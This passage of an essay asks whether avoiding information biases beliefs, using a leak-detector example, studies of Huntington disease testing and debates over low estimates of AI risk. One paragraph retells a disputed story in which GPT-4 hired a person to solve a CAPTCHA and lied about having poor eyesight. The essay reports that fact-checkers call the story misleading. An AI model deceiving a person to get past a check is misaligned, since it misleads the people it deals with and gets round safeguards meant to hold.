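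Early stopping accounts for only part of this. Because most boilers don't leak, 52% of the tenants would end up low even if they all checked both detectors. Stopping when the first detector is silent raises that share to 68%, but that doesn't mean the tenants who stopped are too complacent. If all 68 checked the second detector, 16 would go back up to 20% and the other 52 would drop to 1.5%, so their average would still be 5.9%.

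Only the bottom row resembles the ostrich effect, since these tenants stop looking when the news turns bad. Stopping then doubles the share who end up with an estimate above 20%. Half of the tenants who hear a first alarm have no leak, but those who are too afraid to check a second detector don't find this out, so their estimates stay at 50%.

Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and would never sit on one again, even a cold one. People who give up on a restaurant after one bad meal don't find out whether the cook was having an off night, while people who liked their first meal come back and can correct a mistaken impression. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that if people update correctly, their average belief still equals their prior, however their early results affect how much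 more they sample. But when both the quality of something and people's readings of it follow a bell curve, a habit of sampling more after good results leaves most people thinking it is worse than their prior suggested, and a habit of sampling more after bad results leaves most thinking it is better.

The effect is modest in Denrell's examples. His simulated learners took two readings, then ten more if the first two were encouraging and one more if they were not. All of them knew that only half of the things they might be measuring are worse than average, but 57.7% came to believe that theirs was when readings were very noisy, and 53.4% did when there was less noise. The optimists were fewer, but they had taken more readings and so held more extreme beliefs, which kept the average belief unchanged.

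Le Mens and Denrell (2011) prove in *Rational Learning and Information Sampling* that systematic errors can arise even among people who process their information perfectly and know exactly how they got it. This can happen when their search is "interested", meaning that they care about the experiences themselves as well as what they learn from them. A diner who wants a good dinner has no reason to go back to a restaurant that is probably bad, even if she knows that her one visit may have misled her.

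*Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) contains a similar theorem about danger. A person repeatedly chooses between a safe option and one with a small, unknown chance of a bad outcome, and follows a standard rule for deciding when to stop experimenting. If the bad outcome is rare enough for the risk to be worth taking, she either experiments forever and learns the true probability, or stops and overestimates it. This is because she stops only when her estimate is high enough to make the safe option look better, and after that she gets no new evidence to correct it.

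If people turn away from a danger because the first news was frightening, they usually end up too worried. One would expect a group's estimates to be low if its members instead lost interest after hearing something reassuring or unconvincing. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes the economist Philip Trammell's description of this second habit. People hear a first round of arguments for an unusual claim, and those who find them weak drop out. The rest hear a second round, and so on. After a few rounds, most of those who know the deeper arguments believe the claim, whether or not it is true.

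The tenants who borrow a second detector only after an alarm behave this way. Those who checked both detectors estimate 50% on average, while those who checked only one estimate 5.9%. A survey would find that the better informed tenants are much more worried. But the second detector did not raise the average, because everyone who borrowed it was already at 50%.

### Mistakes that do lower the average

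The average stays at 20% only if people treat the evidence correctly. Here is what happens to it when the tenants, who now have one detector each, make various mistakes:

| What the tenants do | Average final estimate |
|---|---|
| Check the detector and reason correctly | 20% |
| Leave the detector in the drawer | 20% |
| Treat an alarm as half as strong as it is | 15% |
| Forget alarms but remember silences | 10% |
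| Take out the battery and find the silence reassuring | 5.9% |

An alarm is four times as likely with a leak as without one. Tenants in the third row treat it as only twice as likely, so their estimate rises to 33% when it should rise to 50%. Those in the fourth row go back to 20% after an alarm, as if they had never heard it, but they still lower their estimate when the alarm stays silent.

Explaining evidence away and forgetting it are also forms of information avoidance, but they affect beliefs differently from refusing to look. Someone who reads about a danger but gives the unwelcome parts too little weight will, on average, underestimate it, whereas someone who never looks has no new information to distort. A person who has read everything about a danger may therefore have a more biased estimate than one who has read nothing.

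In the last row, the error comes after the refusal, when the tenant treats the detector's silence as evidence that there is no leak. A detector without a battery is silent whether or not there is a leak, so her estimate should stay at 20%. The mistake is easier to make when the arrangement is less obvious. A man who has asked his doctor to call only with good news may forget the request and remember only that the doctor has never called with bad news. Someone who stops following the people who write about a danger may notice a few months later that nobody seems worried about it any more. Demski's general point is that a person should compare seeing the evidence with not seeing it, and ask how likely each was if the claim were true and if it were false.

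Denrell also considers learners who average all their readings without allowing for how few they have. Two discouraging readings followed by only one more make up two thirds of the total, while two encouraging readings followed by ten more make up a sixth. Bad first impressions therefore count for too much. In this case the average belief about the thing's quality is too low, by 0.14 when a typical reading is off by 1. This mistake would lead someone who turns away from frightening news to overestimate the danger.

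### Arguments that a person has not heard

The tenant knows what her detector might do and how likely each result is. A person who declines to read an argument knows much less. Still, if she is certain that reading it would raise her estimate to 50%, it is hard to see why her estimate shouldn't be 50% already.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen turned this thought into a general requirement in 1984. His reflection principle concerns what a person should believe now, supposing that she will later give a claim *A* the probability *q*:

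P(A | my later probability for A is q) = q

So her probability now should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have later, which is roughly how Briggs states the reflection principle in *Distorted Reflection*. The principle extends the expected-posterior rule, which is about evidence, to any change of mind that a person foresees.

Critics attack that extension. Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, imagines someone who is sure that after ten drinks she would be unable to drive safely but would think she could. She should not now adopt the belief that she could drive safely after ten drinks. Van Fraassen (1995) says that most of his critics' examples resemble the story of Ulysses, who knew that the Sirens' song would disorder his mind and had himself tied to the mast.

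A sceptic who is told that a month among people worried about AI would change his mind may agree without becoming more worried. If he expects that they would give him good reasons, he should be more worried now. If he expects that he would give in because everyone around him agreed, he can discount the change, as in the example of the ten drinks. The prediction alone doesn't show which reason would change his mind, and people who make the prediction usually disagree about that with people who shrug it off.

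A more basic objection is that nobody can calculate the effect of an argument without knowing what it is. A student may know every axiom of geometry and still be undecided about a theorem. A proof then makes her certain without telling her any new fact about the world. The probability rules describe ideal reasoners, who would have seen the proof at once. Spohn (2023) limits the reflection principle to empirical matters because he doesn't think these methods apply to formal ones.

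People can reasonably be surprised by an argument, as the objection holds, but not in a direction they foresaw. If the student had good reason to expect a proof rather than a refutation, she should have leaned towards believing the theorem from the start. The rule applies imperfectly to AI risk arguments, because they combine facts about AI systems with reasoning about what follows from those facts. But if a person has no idea which way an unread argument would move her estimate, the estimate isn't too low by her own standards.

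Carlsmith describes a case where people probably could have predicted which way their views would move. Each time a company released a more capable AI model, he watched people become more worried about AI risk, even though they should have expected better models. Carlsmith himself first heard the arguments in 2013 and came to find them strong, but the danger felt abstract to him for years. He thinks people who expect future systems to frighten them should be frightened in advance. If he is right, some people's estimates were too low by their own standards because they had not accounted for what they already expected, not because they had refused to look at evidence.

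### When an advocate chooses the evidence

A detector sounds whether or not an alarm helps anybody's case, but an advocate picks what to mention. Yudkowsky's essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* explains why this matters with a coin that is equally likely to favour heads two to one or tails two to one. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. What the listener should conclude depends on how the speaker chose those flips:

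| How the speaker chooses what to report | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Picks three flips before seeing any results | 89% |
| Names three heads whenever there are at least three | 59% |
| Names every head | 5.9% |

A head is twice as likely from a coin that favours heads as from one that favours tails, so three flips chosen in advance that all land heads give odds of eight to one that the coin favours heads. A speaker who searches ten flips for three heads will almost always find them if the coin favours heads, but he will also find them 70% of the time if it favours tails, so his report is weak evidence. If he has named every head, the other seven flips were tails, and his report is strong evidence that the coin favours tails.

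Most advocates resemble the speaker in the middle row. A determined advocate can find some respectable arguments for a false claim, so hearing a few should move a listener less than if she had found them in an impartial search. She also misses less information by declining to listen.

Ignoring advocates altogether would be a mistake. Yudkowsky's companion essay, *The Bottom Line*, describes a clever arguer who writes down whichever conclusion a client has paid for and then looks for reasons. Demski recalls taking this to mean that he should ignore such a person's arguments, and for a while he made an exception only for mathematical proofs. He now considers the rule absurd, because anyone who applied it consistently would ignore a proof whose author had only looked for proofs. He suggests that a listener first ask how good a case she would expect an advocate to make. A better case should then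 raise her estimate, and a worse one should lower it, even if it sounds favourable. An essay on the economics site Econlib applies this to brilliant friends, whose mediocre arguments for a belief should count against it.

Yudkowsky also warns against using filtering as an excuse to dismiss unwelcome arguments. A person who already knows the best arguments for her own side can't assume that an opponent has concealed more of them. This warning applies to sceptics who know the debate well, but someone hearing only one side for the first time has good reason to be careful.

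### What "the evidence that would raise them" assumes

A neighbour who has heard the detector sounding through the wall knows the result, so he can truthfully say that the tenant is avoiding evidence that would raise her estimate. He can't say this if he knows only that the detector is still in the drawer, and his best bet then is that looking would lower her estimate.

People who say that sceptics of AI risk are avoiding evidence that would raise their estimates are claiming to be like the first neighbour, because they have read the arguments and found them alarming. But the two sides disagree partly about how strong the arguments are, which makes an argument less like an alarm that everyone can hear. The claim also assumes that the rest of the evidence would not cancel out the alarming part. Someone who avoids the whole subject misses both the alarming arguments and the replies to them.

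The claim can still be true, and a critic could test it by having sceptics read the arguments and seeing whether their estimates rise. But he can't treat every outcome as support, as the court that Spee described did. If he says that sceptics who haven't read the arguments are hiding from them, and that those who have read them and remain unconvinced are explaining them away, then no sceptic could count against his theory. If he would count a rise in their estimates after reading as evidence that avoidance had kept them low, he has to count the lack of a rise as evidence that it hadn't.

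## What untested people at risk of Huntington disease believe

The investor studies recorded who checked their portfolios, but not what the people who didn't check believed. Studies of Huntington disease come closer to showing whether people who avoid information underestimate their risk, because doctors could estimate a person's real risk and compare it with the risk that person stated.

Huntington disease destroys nerve cells in the brain. It usually begins between the ages of 30 and 50, causes involuntary movements, mental decline and psychiatric problems, and leads to death about 20 years later. It has no cure. A mutation in a single gene causes the disease, and one faulty copy is enough, so a child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of carrying it. A blood test has been available since 1993. Apart from a small group with borderline results, everyone who carries the mutation will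 develop the disease if they live long enough, and nobody else will.

The risk does not stay at 50% throughout life. Possible symptoms raise it, and years without symptoms lower it. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, give these figures for a typical person with no signs of the disease:

| Age | Chance of carrying the mutation |
|---|---|
| 26–30 | 49% |
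| 36–40 | 45% |
| 41–45 | 37% |
| 46–50 | 24% |
| 51–55 | 12% |
| 56–60 | 4% |

### Who took the test

Oster and colleagues used data from PHAROS, a study that followed 1,001 people at risk in the United States and Canada for up to ten years from 1999. None had taken the genetic test when they joined. About every nine months they answered a questionnaire and had a neurological examination, after which the examiner rated how likely they were to have the disease. Participants never saw these ratings. Researchers also analysed everyone's DNA, but neither the participants nor the examiners learned the results.

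About 7% of the people whose status was uncertain took the test elsewhere, and about 5% took it before they had any signs. *Factors related to genetic testing in adults at risk for Huntington disease* gives a higher figure of 104 people (10%), probably because it includes people who already knew from their symptoms that they were ill.

The laboratory charges $200 to $300, and counselling may double the bill. Insurance would cover the test, but many people pay for it themselves to keep the result private. These costs do not seem to explain why people avoid the test. In Canada, where a bad result does not threaten anyone's health cover, 7% took the test in advance, compared with 5% in the United States. When participants joined, 20% said the financial cost was an important reason for not taking the test and 8% said the same of the time it took, while 60% cited a preference for living with uncertainty.

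*The choice not to undergo genetic testing for Huntington disease* (Anderson, Eberly and colleagues, 2019) examined the reasons 733 people gave for not being tested. According to Georgetown University Medical Center's *Why Adults at Risk for Huntington's Disease Choose Not to Learn* (2019), the two main reasons were that no effective treatment or cure existed and that nobody can undo the knowledge. The second reason is hard to fit into the standard account, in which nobody would want to undo knowledge.

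Together, the two reasons make a fair case for waiting. Participants, who answered between 1999 and 2008, were optimistic that within ten years doctors would be able to ease or postpone the symptoms. People who wait can still take the test once there is a drug, whereas those who take it now can't unlearn the result. Some people also put off the test to protect their families. *A Scoping Review of the Lived Experiences of Individuals With Huntington's Disease* quotes a young adult who had done so because a bad result might crush their father and siblings more than themselves.

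Among people who took the test, 56% of those without the mutation were less depressed afterwards. Depression stayed the same or got worse for 64% of carriers. That figure combines carriers whose depression did not change with those who got worse, so it is weak evidence about how much the news hurt them.

We can learn more about people's motives from when they take the test than from how many take it. People were most likely to take it when the examiner was nearly certain that they had the disease, and many took it soon after new signs appeared. A risk that fell below 50% with age prompted nobody to take it. Among participants who acknowledged having symptoms, 30% had taken the test in one study and 75% in another. Many people at risk therefore avoid the test while they could learn something from it and take it once it can only confirm what they know. One practical reason is that a confirmed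 diagnosis may help with a disability claim. But *Factors related to genetic testing* found that apathy and other behavioural problems at the start of the study predicted later testing better than movement problems did.

### What they thought their chances were

At each visit, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they thought it was that they carried the mutation. Untested people gave an average answer of 43%. The average rose from about 40% among those with few signs of the disease to only just over 50% as the real risk approached 100%. Across the whole group, an extra ten points of real risk was associated with less than one extra point of stated risk (a slope of 0.09). Among people the examiner was at least 99% sure had the disease, the average estimate was 52%, and 11% said there was no chance that they carried the mutation.

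Many people might have answered 50% simply because they had known that number since childhood. When Oster and colleagues excluded everyone who gave that answer, the averages still ranged only from about 37% to 52%.

They describe the whole group as too optimistic, but the evidence for this is weak among people with few signs. They compare the 40% that these people gave with the 50% risk that everyone in the group is born with. But the average participant was about 42 when the study began, and by the researchers' own figures a person of that age with no signs has a 37% chance of carrying the mutation, so an answer of 40% is about right. The clear error is among people with signs, whose estimates hardly changed.

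### How they lived

People who know they carry the mutation live differently from people who know they don't. For example, they are more likely to retire in a given year and to make large changes to their finances. Oster and colleagues asked which of these two groups uncertain people resembled. The table compares each group with people who knew they did not carry the mutation. It shows how many percentage points more likely each group was to report an event in the past year, after adjusting for age, sex and education. "Strong signs" means signs that imply a risk above 90%.

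| Event in the past year | Know they carry it | Uncertain, no signs | Uncertain, strong signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy (self or partner, under 40) | 20.0 | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| Divorce (if married) | 4.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Retirement | 5.8 | −0.7 | 3.2 |
| Major financial change | 15.8 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Change in recreation | 11.7 | −4.8 | 1.0 |
| All five combined | 10.2 | −0.6 | 1.9 |

If people with strong signs had acted in proportion to their risk, their combined figure would be about 9 points. It was 1.9, with a margin of error of about 5 either way, so they did live much more like people without the mutation. The figures for individual events are far less certain. The margin for pregnancy is about 18 points, and the retirement figure for people with strong signs is more than halfway to the figure for known carriers. The list of events on which known carriers differ also changed slightly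 between versions of the study. In their 2011 working paper, Oster and colleagues found that known carriers were more likely to marry and no more likely to divorce, but the published article reports that they were more likely to divorce and no more likely to marry.

The "uncertain" columns contain only people who estimated their risk as between the extremes. Anyone with strong signs who had concluded that they were ill went into the first column instead. The last column therefore describes people who had seen strong signs, or could have seen them, and were still unconvinced.

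Even so, untested people who live like those without the mutation don't necessarily believe they lack it. Every event in the table is a change, and people who have had no definite news may just carry on as before. Oster and colleagues cite research that found a similar pattern in women with a family history of breast cancer, who had more cancer screening after a bad genetic result and no less after a good one. The women may have been assuming good news before the test, or they may simply have needed bad news to change their routine.

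The standard account can also explain this behaviour if planning for illness and then staying well is much worse than planning for health and then falling ill. It would have to be nine times as bad for someone with a 90% risk to keep living as if healthy. Oster and colleagues asked 300 members of the public whether they would rather retire, or have children, too early or too late. The answers were fairly evenly divided, which does not support such a large difference, although the researchers did not ask how much worse one mistake would be than the other.

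### A model in which people believe what suits them

Kőszegi's model cannot explain these answers, because the frightened patient in it always knows her true odds. Oster and colleagues use a different model, optimal expectations, which Brunnermeier and Parker published in 2005. In this model, people hold the beliefs that best balance present comfort against the harm from later mistakes. They don't have to do this knowingly, since someone can arrive at a comfortable belief by paying no attention to the signs against it.

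Suppose that being healthy is worth 1 to a woman and being ill is worth 0, if she has planned her life for the right outcome. Planning for the wrong one lowers either value by *L*, which is less than 1. Her true risk is *p*. Without a test, she can believe her risk is any number *q*, but she must plan for health if *q* is 50% or less and for illness if it is more. Her expectations also affect how she feels in the meantime (anticipatory utility), and these feelings count *d* times as much as what finally happens to her.

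If she plans for health, her total is

d[1 − q(1 + L)] + 1 − p(1 + L)

and if she plans for illness, it is

d(1 − q)(1 − L) + (1 − p)(1 − L)

The first part of each line is how she feels while she waits, which depends on what she believes. The second part is what she can really expect, which depends on the truth. In both lines she is better off the smaller *q* is, so she believes in the lowest risk that fits her plan. That is zero if she plans for health and 50% if she plans for illness. With those beliefs put in, planning for health is at least as good when

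d + 1 − p(1 + L) ≥ d(1 − L)/2 + (1 − p)(1 − L)

which simplifies to

p ≤ 0.5 + d(1 + L)/(4L)

If *d* is 0.2 and *L* is 0.5, the limit is 65%. A woman with a true risk of 60% would believe that she was in no danger and plan for a long healthy life. (The working paper prints this formula with a minus sign in one place, which the published version corrects.)

A test guarantees that she plans correctly, but it also takes away her freedom to believe what she likes. Her total with a test is (1 + d)(1 − p), minus whatever the test costs her in money and trouble. As long as her risk is below the limit, the test is therefore worth

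p(L − d)

before that cost. If she is ill, the test saves her from a mistake worth *L*. In exchange, she gives up some of the comfort of feeling certain that she is well, and she gives up more of it the higher her risk is. With the same numbers as before:

| True risk | What she believes without a test | Value of the test before its cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0% | 0.15 |
| 65% | 0% | 0.195 |
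| 80% | 50% | 0.09 |
| 95% | 50% | −0.015 |

If feelings did not count, the test would be worth 0.25 to her at a risk of 50%. Anticipation lowers that to 0.15, so a modest amount of trouble could keep her from taking it. Someone who cares more about her present feelings, with a *d* of 0.6, believes she has no risk until her true risk passes 95%, and would refuse the test even if it were free. A population with both kinds of people would take few tests, but more as signs appeared, as happened in PHAROS.

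In this model, such a woman makes no mistake by refusing the test, and forcing her to take it would make her worse off. Making the test cheaper would not persuade many more people to take it. The 2011 working paper estimates that if the test were free and involved no other burden, the share who take it would rise only from 5% to 10%. Ten cents made the villagers in Malawi much more likely to collect their results, but most of them had good news waiting, while someone at risk of Huntington disease has a roughly even chance of a fatal illness.

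### How well the model fits

The simplest form of the model predicts that an untested person believes her risk is either zero or 50%. Most participants gave answers in between, with a cluster around 40%. Oster and colleagues acknowledge this in the working paper and suggest that people may feel uncomfortable stating a figure very far from the truth, or that anyone who says less than 50% means she doesn't think she has the mutation.

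A simpler explanation for the same answers is that people may learn early in life that their risk is about half and never revise it much. If the two possible mistakes are equally bad, someone who believes her risk is 40% will plan for health because she thinks it the likelier outcome, and her plans will look the same as those of someone who is sure she is clear. This would explain both the stated risks and the way people lived, without any wish to believe good news. It does not explain why they refused the test, which would be worth 0.2 to her in the example above. Explaining the refusal requires dread, trouble, or some other reason, such as the ones participants gave.

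The model also fits people at high risk only if planning mistakes are very harmful. Someone who lives as if healthy at a 90% risk, but would accept a free test, must have *L* above 0.6. Planning for the wrong future would then be more than 60% as bad as having the disease, which seems too high for a mistake like retiring at the wrong time. People who would never take the test are easier to fit because, in the model, their feelings can outweigh the harm from any mistake.

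The optimal expectations model better explains why some people take the test only to confirm what they know. Once symptoms have convinced someone that she is ill, she has no comfortable belief left to protect, so even a small benefit from having proof is enough reason to test. Oster and colleagues had to add that benefit to the model. They also say their data do little to distinguish optimal expectations from another model of wishful thinking. Procrastination is a weaker explanation because it would explain why people put off the test but not why those with obvious signs still gave themselves even odds of having the disease.

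### Whether people noticed their own signs

Another explanation is that the disease itself stops people from noticing its symptoms. Neurologists call this unawareness anosognosia, and it is common in Huntington disease. A patient may not notice that her hands move constantly, even when everyone around her can see it.

*Unawareness of motor phenoconversion in Huntington disease* (McCusker, Gunn and colleagues, 2013) followed 550 carriers of the mutation. Of these, 38 developed movement problems clear enough for a definite diagnosis, and 18 of the 38 reported no such problems at the time. Because they had joined a study of carriers, they had much less reason than the PHAROS participants to hope that they did not have the mutation, but they could still hope that the illness had not started. Those who were unaware were also less depressed, perhaps because denial was protecting them or because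 depressed people pay more attention to their symptoms.

Clinicians have trouble telling unawareness from avoidance. Van der Zwaan, Roos and de Bot (2025), in *Anosognosia and avoidant coping do not impact work in early Huntington's disease*, studied 117 Dutch carriers who were working or had recently stopped. They found some indication of unawareness in 18% of carriers without definite movement problems and 45% of those with them. Cognitive decline was the best predictor of unawareness, which suggests that brain damage contributes to it. But people who usually cope with trouble by avoiding it also showed more unawareness, and van der Zwaan and colleagues suspect that clinicians sometimes confuse avoidance and unawareness. Physicians judged 13 people unaware and neuropsychologists 17, but they agreed on only six.

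Oster and colleagues considered whether mental symptoms had confused their participants. They reply that estimates failed to rise even among people with mild signs, who were unlikely to be impaired, and that confusion should not push answers consistently downwards. This is a good reply about confusion, but it doesn't rule out unawareness, which would lower answers because a person who misses her symptoms has no reason to raise her estimate. Their graph of stated and real risk does allow for people who fail to notice symptoms, but they base the allowance on how often people who know they carry the mutation notice symptoms of the same severity, and known carriers may watch themselves more closely. The comparison between an average answer of 52% and an examiner who is 99% sure includes no such allowance.

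Selection could also have lowered that average. Participants with strong signs were the most likely to take the test, which removed them from the untested group. If the people who took their signs seriously left, those who remained would look more optimistic than the original group.

A rough calculation suggests how much unawareness and selection together could explain. Take 100 people in their early forties whose signs make the disease 99% certain. Suppose 47 don't notice the signs, as in McCusker's study, and estimate their risk at 37%, which would be correct for someone their age without signs. The other 53 notice and say 99%. Of these, 16 (30%) take the test and drop out of the comparison. The remaining 84 people give an average estimate of 64%. The actual average was 52%, so most of the gap from 99% could arise among people with no wish to deceive themselves. The calculation combines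 figures from different groups of patients and could easily be off by ten points.

Missing the signs of the disease cannot explain why 11% said there was no chance. A 43-year-old who has missed every sign should still put her risk at about 37%, and even in her late fifties she should not put it at zero. The answers of zero are the study's best evidence that some people believed what they wanted to, although some respondents may have misread the scale.

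Other kinds of selection look less serious. The participants had volunteered for a long study of the disease, two thirds of them were women, and they were well educated, so they had probably thought about their risk more than most people in their position, which should have made their estimates better. Oster and colleagues worried that the study left out people who had taken the test when young, but these are a small minority, and the results were nearly the same among participants who joined before the age of 45. Kayson, Eberly and colleagues found that carriers were about as likely as others to stay in the study, but more likely to develop new depression and a heightened risk of suicide, though none had learned their result from the study. Either the disease was already affecting their mood or some of them suspected the truth, and either way not knowing gave them limited protection.

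### What refusing the test did to their estimates

Refusing the test cannot by itself have caused the low estimates. If a woman's signs of the disease put her risk at 99%, her estimate should still be 99% after she turns down the test. If she estimates 52% instead, it is because she failed to notice the signs, explained them away, or never thought to revise a number she learned as a child.

The participants with few signs of the disease are a useful comparison because the main evidence they lacked was the test result. Their average estimate was about right for their age. Those who carried the mutation must have underestimated their risk and the rest must have overestimated it, but these errors roughly cancelled out, as they did for the tenants who left the detector in the drawer.

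Refusing the test did have a drawback for people with strong signs, because it let them go on underestimating their risk. A test would have raised the average estimate in that group from about 52% to nearly 100%, so the examiners could truthfully have said that these people were avoiding evidence that would raise their estimates. That would not have been true of a 43-year-old with no signs, who was more likely to get good news than bad.

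The low estimates may even have come before the decision not to be tested. A test looks less useful to someone who thinks she is probably healthy, and it would have seemed useless to the people who saw no chance that they carried the mutation.

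## Whether people with low AI risk estimates have avoided the arguments

Doctors could compare what people at risk of Huntington disease believed with their real chance of having it, but nobody can check estimates of AI risk this way, because the real probability of a catastrophe is unknown. One can still ask whether people with low estimates have avoided the arguments for higher ones, and if so, why. Some people who worry about AI think many low estimates come from not wanting to look at those arguments. Many sceptics reply that they have looked and found the arguments weak, or a distraction from more urgent problems. Others point out that high estimates can be just as unexamined.

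### People who did not want to look

Yoshua Bengio gives the best testimony that people avoid the arguments. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI systems, and since 2023 he has warned that such systems could drive humanity extinct. The journalist Garrison Lovely interviewed him that autumn for Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*. Bengio recalled that David Krueger, a master's student he supervised, was very concerned about the danger, but that he himself paid it little attention because it seemed far away and AI would bring many benefits first. He added that he, like many people, "didn't really want to look in places that were not comfortable".

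In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio describes reading a preprint of *Human Compatible*, the 2019 book in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that people could lose control of machines whose goals differ from their own. Bengio understood the argument but did not take in what it meant for his own career, and he went on feeling good about his work. He writes that it is painful to think one may have helped build something very destructive, and that people tend to brush the thought aside or turn to reassuring arguments.

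So Bengio read the book rather than refusing its argument, but then gave it little attention, which is another form of avoidance that Golman and colleagues describe. The thought he found painful was also mainly about himself. He had to face the possibility that his life's work in AI was a mistake, which a dentist hearing the same argument would not.

Bengio had other reasons as well. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to seem threatening. He also found it hard to see how anyone could make machines safe before knowing how they would work. If he was right, reading more would have been of little use. He changed his mind after using ChatGPT. At first he looked for its failures, but within a month or two it had impressed him, and he came to expect human-level AI within 5 to 20 years. He read more about AI safety as his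 concern grew. New evidence about AI therefore seems to have influenced him more than any argument he had been avoiding. He may also judge his earlier self too harshly, since someone who has changed his mind can easily believe he was avoiding the evidence when he simply held a different opinion.

In a more recent account, *Thinking about the future of AI shouldn't feel like choosing options from a buffet*, Masley (2026) writes that he is upbeat by temperament and likes technology, and that a low estimate suits the kind of person he wants to be. He has a strong aversion to thinking about catastrophe, partly because it is emotionally intense, but he suspects that his wish to be that kind of person matters more. He reads about AI risk anyway, so if his estimate is too low, the reason is how he weighs what he reads.

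In *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, applies the same kind of explanation to nearly everyone. The group says most people first respond to the subject with ridicule, denial and disbelief because they expect life to go on as normal, are uncomfortable with ideas that clash with their beliefs, and don't want to think about death. On this account, people who call the worried scientists a cult, or part of an industry publicity campaign, may be choosing a more comfortable explanation.

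PauseAI assumes that the danger is real, so disbelief seems to need a psychological explanation. Someone who thinks the arguments are bad will see no need for one. PauseAI also says that superintelligent AI triggers none of our innate fears, and that fear often comes only after long thought. If so, most people who have never considered the subject are not yet afraid of it, and fear can't have kept them from considering it unless they foresaw how they would feel.

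Some of PauseAI's other explanations don't involve fear of AI. It says that the arguments are technical and full of jargon, and that every earlier prediction of the end of the world has failed. It also cites reputation, quoting the AI researcher Jeff Clune, who said that admitting to worry was once almost dangerous for a career. This suggests that some researchers who gave low estimates in public had higher ones in private.

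### People who find the arguments weak or distracting

The science writer Philip Ball knows the history of warnings about AI well. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives, and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball replies that none of this is new, and mentions Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and the book that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in 2025. He objects that journalists hardly asked where the claims came from and assumed that the people who build the technology must know best. He thinks the AI industry has set the terms of the debate, and that the real counter-argument is about this framing rather than about probabilities.

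Distrust of the source explains Ball's position better than unfamiliarity with the arguments, and such distrust was also one of the better predictors of avoidance in the medical studies. His objection is a good reason to give Hubinger's figure less weight, but it gives people no reason to lower the estimate they already had. To show that the risk is small, a sceptic needs an argument about AI as well as one about the people who warn of it.

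Some researchers criticise the arguments themselves. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects their reactions to a 2023 survey by the research organisation AI Impacts, which asked thousands of AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, pointed out that some questions required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts.

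Van Erven also says that vague talk of extinction draws attention away from more urgent problems. This is a claim about priorities. A person could give AI catastrophe a 5% chance and still prefer to work on discrimination or privacy. The claim may therefore explain why someone doesn't read the arguments, but it isn't a reason for a low estimate. Bengio told Time that the two concerns are no more opposed than adapting to climate change and limiting it. He suggested that people who have spent years fighting for one cause may feel pushed aside when another comes up. He may be right about some of them, but this again explains opponents' views by their feelings.

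### People who worry without much study

Polling suggests that people who have not studied the arguments do not generally give low estimates of AI risk. In a survey of 1,770 American adults in late October 2025 (Yahoo/YouGov, 2025), 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, according to the blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026).

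Few of these people can have studied the matter closely, and their answers are not very consistent. Android Central reports that 61% of the same sample thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. If everyone answered both questions, at least 14% must have said both that AI would probably destroy humanity and that it would probably never be smarter than people. Many respondents were probably agreeing with whatever sounded plausible at the time, though the two answers don't quite contradict each other, since people could use a fairly stupid machine to do terrible damage.

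Worry was still high in September 2026, after Coxon's resignation. SmarterArticles describes a poll of 2,064 Americans for POLITICO in which 17% said AI was almost certain to destroy humanity some day, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. These answers aren't probabilities, and an AI researcher who says 5% might also call the risk moderate, so the polls don't show that the public's estimates are higher than the experts'. But many people are willing to tell a pollster that humanity may not survive, which would be unexpected if denial were the usual response.

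Politics appears to explain some of the worry. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. The share is now 61% among liberals and 44% among conservatives. Both groups could have read the same arguments. Liberals may have read more of them, but it seems likelier that many people on each side followed politicians and commentators they already trusted.

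Knowledge has no consistent relationship with worry in these surveys. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against the race to build superhuman AI, found that Americans who scored high on knowledge of AI were more likely than others to see its risks as a good reason not to develop advanced systems. When YouGov asked about technology in general, 43% of people who had worked in the technology industry were concerned that it would end the human race, as were 41% of all adults. Neither question measures whether people know the arguments about AI risk.

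Some worry also comes from inaccurate stories. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told several large audiences that OpenAI's GPT-4, unable to solve a CAPTCHA, went online, hired a person to solve it and falsely told him it had poor eyesight. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Amanda Gefter checks the story against the transcripts of the experiment and calls it wildly misleading. A listener who raised her estimate of AI risk because of that story should lower it again, however large the real danger is. Bengio also asks people with strong views on both sides, including himself, to examine the emotions behind their certainty.

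Public worry has so far led to little action. SmarterArticles notes that in February 2026 only about 300 people joined a march in London that PauseAI called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. One more marcher makes almost no difference, so even someone who is terrified has a reason to stay at home. The low turnout therefore need not mean that people disbelieve what they tell pollsters.

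### What AI researchers know about the arguments

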